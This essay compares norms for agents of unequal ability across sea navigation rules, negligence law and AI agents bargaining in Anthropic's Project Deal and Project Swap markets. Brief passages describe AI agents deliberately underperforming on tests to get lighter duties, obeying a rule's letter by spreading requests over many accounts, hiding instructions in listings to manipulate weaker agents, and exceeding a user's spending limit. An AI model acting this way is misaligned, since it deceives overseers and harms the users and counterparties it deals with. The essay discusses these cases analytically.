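Rule 17 makes the norm more resilient, in Ågotnes and colleagues' sense, because one vessel's failure need not cause a collision if the other is watching. *Safety lessons* (2011), from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), describes a case where this second defence failed. A ferry that had not done enough to avoid a collision collided with the fishing vessel *Homeland*, with loss of life, although the watchkeeper on *Homeland* could still have acted.

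### A cargo ship meets a trawler

A cargo ship is heading north in open water on a clear night. A trawler is ahead to its left, heading east.

1. The cargo ship's officer takes several compass bearings of the trawler. They hardly change as the trawler gets closer, which Rule 7 treats as a risk of collision.
2. The officer sees a green light above a white one, so the trawler has its nets out.
3. Neither vessel is overtaking and there is no channel or traffic lane, so Rule 18 applies and the cargo ship must keep clear.
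4. The cargo ship has to act early, with a change large enough for the trawler's crew to notice. It can turn to pass well behind the nets, or slow down until the trawler has crossed.
5. The trawler keeps its course and speed, and its crew watches in case the cargo ship does nothing.

Now suppose the trawler has its nets on board and is heading home, with everything else unchanged. It is then an ordinary power-driven vessel and may not show fishing lights. The cargo ship is on the trawler's starboard side, so the trawler must give way and the cargo ship must hold its course.

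The trawler's skipper could leave the fishing lights on when not fishing to make the cargo ship go round. Rule 26 forbids this, and Rule 20 bans any other lights at night that could be mistaken for the prescribed ones. The cargo ship's officer cannot check whether there is a net in the water. But the lie saves the trawler only a short detour, and a vessel engaged in fishing must not impede any other vessel in a narrow channel or a traffic lane. This duty works like the limit attached to the lenient tier in the worked model. If a false signal contributes to a collision, the owner, master and crew may also be held responsible.

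The opposite error is more dangerous. If the trawler has its nets out but shows no fishing lights, the cargo ship's officer sees a power-driven vessel on the port side and expects it to give way. The trawler's skipper expects the cargo ship to give way, so both hold their course. A similar error can occur with the smallest craft even when they follow the rules, because vessels under 12 metres, unless engaged in diving, don't have to show the signals for being not under command or restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. A small motorboat with a dead engine may therefore look like one that can get out of the way.

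Ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio, and these broadcasts can be faked. *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes an alternative system that authenticates messages to make faking harder. The IMO expects the system's regulations to enter into force in January 2028.

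### Good seamanship as a backstop

A rule fixes in advance what an agent must do, while a standard leaves others to judge afterwards whether the agent acted well enough. Most of the steering requirements are rules in this sense, but Rule 2 is a standard. It has two parts:

- Nothing in the COLREGs excuses a vessel, its owner, master or crew for neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen or the special circumstances require. A master who followed every steering rule may therefore still be at fault.
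- Special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

The second part matters because the rules on giving way and holding course are written for pairs of vessels. Suppose a ship has one power-driven vessel crossing from its right and another from its left. It must give way to the first and hold its course for the second, and it may be unable to do both. If the danger becomes immediate, the master may break whichever duty conflicts with safety. Anyone who later judges that decision must ask what a competent seaman would have done, much as a court in a negligence case asks what a reasonable person would have done.

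The drawback of this freedom is that other vessels cannot predict a departure from the rules. Limiting departures to cases of immediate danger stops masters from setting the rules aside whenever they think they know better.

### How often the rules are broken, and why

There is no reliable figure for how often ships break the COLREGs, because an encounter that ends safely usually leaves no record. Accident investigations cover only the cases that ended badly. The largest official study here, the European Maritime Safety Agency's *Safety analysis of EMCIP data* (2022), covers 8,800 collisions, groundings and contacts (a ship hitting something such as a quay) that European states reported between June 2011 and December 2021. These accidents killed 173 people. About 78% of the accidents that official bodies investigated were linked to human action. That figure doesn't measure how often somebody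 broke the COLREGs, since it includes groundings, which can happen with no other vessel nearby.

EMSA treats human error as a consequence of how crews, companies, procedures and machines interact, rather than as the explanation of an accident. Working methods and organisational factors were among the most common problems. Collisions in the open sea were also more frequent between midnight and about seven in the morning, a period that makes up 29% of the day but had 43% of the 260 collisions.

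British figures are closer to a count of specific breaches. MAIB completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts, and 20 of them involved a lone watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm (which checks that the officer is still alert), or both. International rules require a dedicated lookout in the dark and a working alarm. Some ships had too few people for all the work on board, and some put daily maintenance ahead of the lookout. Crews also gamed the rules by falsifying logbooks and records of rest so that they appeared to comply and avoided sanctions from their companies and port authorities.

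Poor lookout is an old problem. The chief inspector wrote in MAIB (2005) that the required extra lookout had been missing in virtually every collision the branch investigated. Poor lookout also defeats the second defence in Rule 17. In an October 2023 collision described in The Maritime Executive's *Lack of lookouts and poor navigation cited in another accident report*, neither ship's officer was keeping an effective lookout, and neither acted in time.

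The most important difference between ships in these accidents is therefore whether the watchkeeper is awake, which no light shows. A ship whose only watchkeeper has fallen asleep looks the same from outside as one with an alert crew, and it has the same duties under Rule 18. Another signal would not help much, because a sleeping officer cannot switch it on. The changes have to be made on the ship itself, through larger crews and alarms that are harder to disable.

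### When vessels cannot see each other

The order in Rule 18 applies only when one vessel can be seen from the other by eye, not just by radar. In fog, Rule 19 replaces this order with duties that apply to all vessels. Every vessel must proceed at a safe speed. A vessel that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action in good time if there is a risk of collision, and no vessel is entitled to hold its course. A vessel that hears a fog signal ahead must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can steer.

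This addresses the problem of unobservable classes by dropping the tiers. Vessels that would have held their course in clear weather now lose time by slowing down or turning, but a trawler and a cargo ship no longer need to agree on which of them is less able to manoeuvre.

### Ships without a crew

In May 2026, IMO adopted a code for ships that can operate to some degree without human intervention. It took effect on 1 July but is not yet mandatory. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept the target and left the plan for gathering experience with the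 voluntary code to its December 2026 session.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) leaves the collision rules unchanged. An autonomous ship must comply with the COLREGs and has no privilege over conventional ships, so it gets no class of its own in Rule 18. A cargo ship under engine power is a power-driven vessel whether a person or a computer is steering. A special class would have let a company gain priority by building a ship that was worse at avoiding others.

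Good seamanship is harder to transfer to a machine. The code requires a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board, to be responsible at all times and to have the means to intervene. Ships must also keep records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, which should make those decisions easier to judge afterwards. Supervision is the weak point, because a master ashore may have little to do but monitor. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025) quotes British investigators as saying that "humans do not make good monitors".

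### When one side does not fear a collision

The COLREGs work with little policing because a collision is normally bad for both vessels. Where that shared interest weakens, a bold master who ought to give way can exploit Rule 17 by keeping course, knowing that the other vessel must eventually act. Under Rule 17 the give-way vessel keeps its duty throughout, but if a more cautious master turns the other vessel in time, there is no accident to investigate. The bold master has avoided a detour by making the other vessel take one, and will probably do it again.

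An uncrewed ship could make this worse, since its owner risks a hull and cargo while the other vessel's crew risk their lives. Holding a named master and the owner accountable restores some of the missing incentive to avoid a collision, but it does nothing to stop a vessel that intends to ram. In that case, the other vessel only becomes easier to hit if it holds its course, and the COLREGs can at most permit it to break the rules to escape.

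## Negligence law: one standard of care for people of unequal ability

Ships show their class in lights and shapes, so their duties can depend on it, but people show far less about what they can do. Under the law of negligence, someone who carelessly injures another person must pay for the harm. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances and, with a few exceptions, do not consider what the defendant was able to do.

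### The haystack and the learner driver

In the leading early case, a farmer named Menlove built a haystack near cottages belonging to his neighbour Vaughan. Damp hay heats up as it decays, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove that the stack could catch fire. Menlove, who had insured his own stock, answered that "he would chance it". The stack caught fire and two of the cottages burned down.

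A jury found against Menlove, and in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) his lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a test, and that a man who had honestly followed his own best judgment should not have to answer for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The court refused. Chief Justice Tindal said that liability measured by each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

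Menlove may have been slow to understand the danger, or he may have understood it and gambled, since he was insured and his neighbour bore much of the risk. H2O's casebook entry *Vaughan v. Menlove* notes that the danger may have been common knowledge at the time, which makes a gamble more plausible. Under the test his lawyers wanted, the jury would have had to decide whether he had actually understood the danger, and a man who had knowingly taken the risk would have gained by pretending he had not. Under the test of ordinary prudence, he was liable in either case.

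Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a US Supreme Court justice, gave two reasons for the common standard in *The Common Law* (1881). First, courts cannot measure a person's powers and limitations precisely. Second, people who live together need a certain average of conduct from one another, whatever their abilities. This second reason would remain even if courts could measure ability perfectly. Heaven may make allowances for a man born hasty and awkward, Holmes wrote, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as guilty neglect would.

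Only the second reason applied in the English Court of Appeal case *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), because nobody doubted that the defendant was inexperienced. Mrs Weston was having her third driving lesson when she failed to straighten the wheel after a left turn and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of the friend who was teaching her. The court held that she owed him the care of a competent, experienced driver. Lord Denning said that the learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". He also gave weight to compulsory insurance, which meant that an insurer would pay. Lord Justice Megaw objected that a standard that varied with experience would have no natural stopping point, since drivers who have just passed their test also differ in experience. The court halved the damages because the teacher had shared control of the car.

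### When ability counts

Courts do adjust the standard for some differences. The table gives the position in English law, which American courts broadly share.

| Defendant | Standard | Evidence of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Person of poor judgment | Ordinary reasonable person | Mostly the defendant's own word |
| Learner driver | Competent, experienced driver | Learner plates, lack of a full licence |
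| Child | Ordinary child of that age | Date of birth |
| Person with a physical disability | Reasonable person with that disability | Medical examination |
| Person with a mental illness | Usually the ordinary reasonable person | Psychiatric opinion, often disputed |
| Doctor or other professional | Competent member of the profession | Qualifications and the post held |

In *Mullin v. Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when a ruler broke and a piece flew into one girl's eye. The Court of Appeal asked what an ordinarily prudent 15-year-old would have foreseen, and found the other girl not liable.

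How easily others can observe a limitation explains most of the table. Few people can fake their age or blindness to get a lighter duty, but anyone can claim after an accident that they were not intelligent enough to see the danger. Holmes would have excused a "distinct defect" only if everybody could recognise that it made certain precautions impossible.

The lighter duties also have limits. A blind person must take blindness into account when deciding what to do, so one who drives cannot use poor sight as a defense. Many American courts hold a child who drives a car or a motorboat to the adult standard. Like the limit on the lenient tier in the worked model, these limits keep people with a lighter duty out of activities where a lack of ability does the most harm.

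Unlike the model's strong agents, professionals have an incentive to choose the stricter tier, because it brings clients and fees, so some claim more skill than they have. Courts deal with this problem by basing the duty on the role a person takes on. In *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal judged a junior hospital doctor by the post he filled, regardless of his experience.

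The learner driver doesn't fit the pattern, because courts don't lower the standard even though learner plates make the lack of skill visible. But a pedestrian can do little with that information, and a learner can injure them just as badly as any other driver. Courts therefore seem to lower the standard only when the inability is visible and there is also a good reason for the victim to bear the loss.

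### The Hand formula for two farmers

None of this settles how much care is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, struck a tanker and sank. The attendant had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

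*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had an attendant on board during the working hours of daylight.

The formula gives different answers for people with different costs. Suppose two farmers, one skilled and one unskilled, each build a haystack beside cottages, and a fire would do £10,000 of damage to the neighbours. The chance of fire is 10% with no inspections, 4% with one and 1.5% with two. The first inspection therefore saves £600 in expected damage and the second saves £250. An inspection costs the skilled farmer £100, so both inspections are worthwhile. It costs the unskilled farmer £300 in time and hired help, so only the first is worthwhile.

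The table assumes that a farmer pays for any fire if he makes fewer inspections than the court requires, and for none otherwise. Under strict liability, in the last row, he pays for any fire however careful he was.

| Liability rule | Skilled farmer's inspections | Unskilled farmer's inspections | Combined cost of inspections and expected fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must make one | 1 | 1 | £1,200 |
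| Everyone must make two | 2 | 2 | £1,100 |
| Each must make the number worthwhile for him | 2 | 1 | £1,050 |
| Strict liability | 2 | 1 | £1,050 |

If the court requires one inspection, the skilled farmer stops there, because a second would cost him £100 and bring him nothing. If it requires two, the unskilled farmer makes a second inspection even though it costs £50 more than it saves, because two inspections cost him £600, while one inspection plus liability for fires would cost him £700. Full damages make the weaker party take too much care here, whereas in the worked model weak agents facing a demanding norm gave up altogether because the fine was small.

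Ordinary people may judge negligence more by what people usually do than by costs and benefits. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments on lay judgment using language models in place of human subjects, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Both the human subjects and the models showed this pattern. Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

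Hand had rejected custom as the final measure of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he held tug owners responsible for not fitting radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Likewise, if many copies of one AI model judge reasonable care by one another's habits, they could all take too little care without any of them standing out as careless.

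### Letting each actor choose

Strict liability produces the best result in the table without anyone measuring the farmers' ability. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained that an injurer who pays for all the harm will compare it with the cost of preventing it, using knowledge that no court has. The skilled farmer's total cost is lowest with two inspections, at £350, and the unskilled farmer's is lowest with one, at £700. The court needs to know only who caused the fire and how much damage it did. Shavell added that strict liability affects how often people do something dangerous. A farmer who pays for every fire has a reason to ask whether the hay should be near the cottages at all, which courts seldom consider when they examine how carefully it was stacked.

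A uniform negligence standard works like strict liability for people who cannot meet it. Mrs Weston could not yet drive as well as an experienced driver, so her only sure way to avoid liability was not to drive.

The method fails when injurers cannot pay. If each farmer owned only £2,000, a fire could cost him at most a fifth of the damage. The first inspection would then save him £120 and the second £50, so the skilled farmer would make one inspection and the unskilled farmer none. An AI agent that owns nothing has no reason to respond to damages, so the liability has to fall on the person or company that deployed it. Insurance ensures that victims are paid, but insured people may take less care, as Menlove's answer suggests, unless the insurer can see what precautions they take. Victims who are sure of full compensation may also become careless, which is why courts often reduce the damages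 of a victim who was partly at fault.

### When to write the rule in advance

"Take reasonable care" is a standard, and "inspect the hay twice a week" is a rule. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules and standards differ essentially in when someone works out what the law requires, since either can be simple or complicated.

Kaplow compared the costs of drafting, advice and enforcement under rules and standards. A rule costs more to draft because its drafters must study the problem in advance. A standard costs more in advice, because people must predict what a court will decide, and more in enforcement, because the court then has to decide it. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often it is used. Suppose a rule costs £100,000 to draft and a standard costs £10,000, while each use costs £10 in advice and enforcement under the rule and £100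 under the standard. The rule becomes cheaper after 1,000 uses. A rule would therefore be cheaper for driving speeds, which come up far more often than that, while a standard would be cheaper for disposing of a chemical that one factory produces once a decade.

Holmes expected courts to turn standards into rules as similar cases piled up, and he cited the sailing rules as an example of a vague question about negligence that had become precise. He tried to set such a rule himself in 1927, when his opinion for the US Supreme Court in a level-crossing case required a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was coming to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, Justice Cardozo pointed out that this could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. The court went back to asking whether the driver had been reasonably cautious.

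A crude script that can only obey a fixed request limit cannot use a standard, however much advice it is given. A capable agent can interpret a standard with almost no effort, which removes much of Kaplow's argument for rules, but its interpretation may still be idiosyncratic. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better opportunity arose and damages could fully compensate the other side. On the same baseline question, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models are now old, but a gap that wide means that two people could get opposite advice about the same obligation because they asked different models.

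A capable agent can also argue for whichever reading of a standard suits it. A rule leaves less room for argument, but an agent may obey its letter while defeating its purpose, for instance by spreading requests over many accounts to avoid a per-account limit. A mixed population may therefore need both a rule that the simplest agent can follow and a broader standard for agents able to find gaps in the rule. Navigation rules at sea similarly combine specific steering rules with a general requirement of good seamanship.

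Somebody must then apply the standard, and AI judges have so far behaved as though they were applying rules. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not, although it had swayed the human judges slightly. In a lecture summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors. Posner thought this might be a weakness in the models, because law students are also rigid and few people would want them as judges. Rigidity is an advantage when applying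 a norm like the request limit, but it could defeat the purpose of a standard that exists to catch what its drafters did not foresee.

### A standard for each person

In a 2016 article and the book *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat proposed abandoning the common standard. A court would instead compare each defendant with a reasonable person who had that defendant's own characteristics, estimated from data such as driving records. They distinguish skill at reducing risk from the tendency to create it. A clumsy driver finds precautions harder to take, which is a reason to require less care, but also endangers people more, which is a reason to require more. Personalised standards would therefore not always be more lenient towards less able people.

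In the example of the two farmers, a personalised standard saves between £50 and £150 compared with a uniform one. That saving has to cover the cost of gathering the data and of any mistakes in it. Critics also raise several objections of principle.

**Manipulation.** People who know that skill brings heavier duties will hide it, as strong agents did under self-declared tiers. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that courts could combine many sources of information, most of which people generate for other reasons and would harm their own interests by distorting. This is persuasive for years of driving records, but less so for an AI agent's test results, because the agent can deliberately do badly and lose little by it.

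**Weaker incentives to gain skill.** Under the personalised standard, the unskilled farmer spends £300 on one inspection and the skilled farmer spends a total of £200 on two. Training would save the unskilled farmer £100, although it would reduce the total cost of inspections and fires by £350. He would therefore turn down a £200 course that he would take under strict liability. If training only lowered the cost of an inspection to £200, his duty would rise to two inspections, costing him £400, which is £100 more than before. To avoid this problem, Ben-Shahar and Porat propose basing duties on traits that people cannot change, or on the skill that a person ought to have acquired. The second option deals with the problem but restores much of the uniform standard.

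**Unequal treatment.** If the standard of care varied by person, two people could do the same thing and only one would have to pay. The reply is that a uniform duty already burdens people unequally, as it did Menlove, and that treating people differently is fair when the difference is relevant to the risk. Lawmakers could exclude characteristics such as race, but that alone would not be enough because other data, such as a home address, can stand in for them.

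**Privacy.** Courts would need detailed records of people's habits and abilities. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that insurers and technology companies already collect much of this information, and that the law can restrict how courts use it. The companies' existing practice shows only that collecting the information is feasible.

Personalising the standard of care is also difficult because people rely on one another's duties. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing expects every driver to stop, and cannot look up what the law requires of a particular driver. Personalisation is safer for duties that nobody else has to predict, such as how often a farmer must inspect hay.

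### Can AI agents learn to apply a standard?

An agent that reads a standard still has to find out how the community applies it. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argues that open-ended terms such as due process make little sense without institutions that settle disputes about their meaning. Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has set out a research agenda with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for building AI agents with normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust.

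They distinguish competence from compliance. A competent agent does nearly as well for its principal as one that knew the community's norms from the start. A compliant agent avoids acts that the community condemns even when nobody would punish them. An agent can be competent without being compliant, because if it predicts sanctions very well, it can also predict when it will escape them. In the terms used here, such an agent could become a very effective bad-faith actor.

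The agenda also proposes new institutions that an agent could consult in doubtful cases. Suppose a local politician messages a retailer's purchasing agent, urging it to drop a supplier that opposed the politician's re-election. The agent could send the question to a human jury, or to a model that predicts such a jury's decision and that people regularly check against real verdicts. In Kaplow's terms, this would lower the cost of advice and make standards practical for acts that agents perform thousands of times a day.

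*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests normative competence with hidden rules. It placed a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting where everyone else lived under an arbitrary norm, such as leaving by a particular door. Anyone could physically break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone immediately marked whoever did. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it once. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in finding the norm. The best human attempts at each of 25 norms succeeded 88% of the time, which shows that the tasks are feasible but not how well an average person would do.

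The models learned mainly from their own punishments. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed norm 173 times without punishment and gave up the belief only after its own next penalty. An agent that learns reasonable care this way may cause a serious accident before its first sanction. After Li and colleagues trained a small model on related norms, its success rate rose from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

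Two tests gave different results on how easily irrelevant habits mislead a model. In *Reading the Room*, the strongest model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half when copying habits such as opening with a sonnet used up a newcomer's word limit. Young children also copy pointless actions, but less when they lose something by it. In a similar check in *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an unpunished habit for the norm, but the check covered only eight norms, all of which it had already mastered.

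Unlike these hidden rules, a duty of reasonable care is known to everyone, but it is hard to say what it requires. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numerical answers to 25 legal questions. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones but varied much less. They also tended to favour governments and companies. The median person thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on additional safety features, while the median model answer was 5%. For the length of an immigrant's detention before removal, the median was 10 days among people and 90 days among models.

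On some questions, the models seemed to have replaced the standard with a rule. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, most of them answered 24 nearly every time. Patel and colleagues had given no facts about the case and asked for only a number, without reasoning, which may have encouraged stock answers. A burst pipe would justify much less notice, but these answers don't show whether the models would allow for that.

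## A market where strong and weak AI models bargain under the same rules

Lack of skill in bargaining, unlike in driving, mostly hurts the unskilled person. Two people can obey every rule of a market and agree freely on a price, and one can still take most of the gain by haggling better. When AI agents do the haggling, the result may depend on which model each person has. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how much the model matters.

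### One market, run four times

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and what negotiating style they wanted. Each person's answers became the instructions for their agent. The agents then traded without consulting their users again. They used a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, and took turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

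Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Both models traded under the same rules. Participants did not know which market was real or how the four differed until they had answered a survey about the results. In the real market, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

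Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, many participants had a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another, with the same belongings to sell and the same instructions. The table shows the difference the model made. The last column gives the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome for the user | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
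|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

The average price across all four markets was $20.05, so the choice of model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to a buyer or a seller. Losing two deals was also a large effect, since the average participant took part in between five and six per market. Some individual price gaps were much wider. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

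Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, it attributed a difference of only $2.45 to the buyer's model, so part of the $5.55 gap may exist because the two groups of buyers bought different goods. The $2.45 estimate could also be too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

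Users could not make up the difference by telling their agents to bargain harder. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what a seller received or what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the asking prices they set in their interviews, which were about $26 higher. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one talked like a cowboy down on his luck for the whole market at its user's request. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

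The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues for small sums, and both models came from that company. Anthropic also did not make the market especially competitive. In a more competitive market, a strong agent might trick a weak one into revealing the lowest price its user would accept, or hide instructions in a listing to make the weak agent agree to a bad deal.

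The advantage extends beyond Claude. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that in simulated consumer sales, larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, which quotes one of the study's researchers, a buyer with a weaker agent loses only about 2% of the price. Skill may have mattered more in Project Deal because the agents traded second-hand goods, which have no standard price.

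### Why the losers did not complain

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic also showed participants what they had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

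With only 28 people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model, so the ranking does not rule out a modest preference for Opus. But 11 of them preferred their Haiku result and so were unlikely to complain about it.

Baronchelli (2026) argues in *Who governs the swarm?* that people didn't complain because they could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This is true of an ordinary market, but in the ranking question participants could see the alternatives, and many still didn't favour the stronger agent. They may have cared more about which items they ended up with than about a few dollars. An overpayment of $2.45 is also hard to recognise when nobody knows what a used item should cost.

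A loss of about $2.50 on each of five deals comes to $12 or $13 from a budget of $100. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to negotiate far more often than people can. A small disadvantage per deal could then add up to a large one without any single deal looking unfair.

An operator who relies on complaints would therefore probably miss the problem. The operator can see every deal, so it is better placed than the participants to find the problem, but prices alone would not be enough. If richer people buy better agents and also sell better goods, their higher prices may reflect the goods rather than the agents. Anthropic could separate the two effects because it assigned models at random and ran the same market more than once. An operator could do something similar by rerunning a sample of past negotiations with the two sides' models swapped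 and checking how much the prices change.

### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then bargained on an open trading floor for a book that employee would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their taste. The agent agreed with its user about which book was better in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their users.

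Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The repetitions make this firmer evidence than Project Deal's single week, although the traders were again Claude models acting for Anthropic's own staff. The 61% figure also suggests a disadvantage that a better negotiator may not remove, because a user who says little in the interview may get a well-negotiated deal for the wrong book.

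### Four remedies

Nobody in these markets broke a rule, so heavier penalties would not change the results. The remedies below change the market instead. Disclosure is the only one that depends on the weaker party knowing it is weaker.

| Remedy | Must the weaker party know it is weaker? | Advantage the stronger agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing each agent's model | Yes, and it must be able to act on this | All of it, unless the weaker party changes agent or walks away |
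| Minimum quality of agent | No | Any skill above the minimum |
| Posted prices | No | Choosing what to charge and what to buy |
| Auctions with equal budgets | No | Bidding well and using the winnings well |

A market could disclose which model represents each side. The name "Haiku" would mean little to most people, so a warning that buyers with this agent pay about 12% more would be more useful. Even then, users could switch only if they could afford a better agent. A seller who learns that a buyer has a weak agent also has a reason to hold out for a higher price.

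Better information may not help a poor negotiator much. In experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), some agents knew the other side's preferences and formed fairly accurate beliefs about its priorities, but did not reliably benefit from this knowledge. When only the seller had it, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got slightly worse, because sellers made concessions without getting enough in return. Knowing which model an opponent uses is different from knowing its preferences, but a weak agent could fail to benefit from that information in the same way.

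**Minimum quality.** A market could admit only agents that pass a bargaining test. Strong agents would have no reason to hide their ability, because they would need to pass to enter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests that even a low minimum would prevent the worst results. In its simulated supply-chain negotiations, 22.4% of the deals reached by the weakest tier of models left one side with a loss, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. When delay no longer reduced the value of a deal, the weakest tier's figure was still 16.5%.

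Haiku might well pass a test that only screens out loss-making contracts, so its users would still get worse prices. To close that gap, the market would have to require agents to be nearly as good as the best ones, and raise that minimum with each new generation. This would shut out people who cannot afford such agents, unless the market gave everyone one, as Anthropic did in its all-Opus runs.

Some failures can be prevented without testing the models. Stanford HAI describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone although its user wanted to spend $500. A spending limit built into the payment system would stop that purchase whichever model made it.

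With **posted prices**, each seller sets one price and must accept it from anyone, so a buyer with a weak agent pays the same as everyone else. Sellers with weak agents get less protection, because the agent still has to choose the price. Haiku's opening price for the ruby was $20 below Opus's, two thirds of the final $30 gap. Posted prices also make it easy for sellers' agents to match one another's prices, as they did to the penny in Anthropic's pricing game, and every buyer could then pay the same inflated price.

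**Auctions with equal budgets.** Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their proposal on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Every user receives the same amount of virtual currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and queue priority. Each bid should reflect how much the user wants the item. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning no user would prefer another's purchases and unspent currency to their own.

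Suppose two users start with 100 credits each and both want an hour of priority computing. The first user's strong agent buys the hour for 40 credits, while the second user's weak agent pays 55. The second user would prefer the first user's result, which is the same hour with 60 credits left instead of 45, so the allocation fails the test. The operator can detect this without receiving a complaint or knowing which models the agents use. The test is harder to apply when users buy different things, because the operator must then learn from the agents how much each user would value the other's purchases. Project Swap suggests that agents may not know their users well enough to say.

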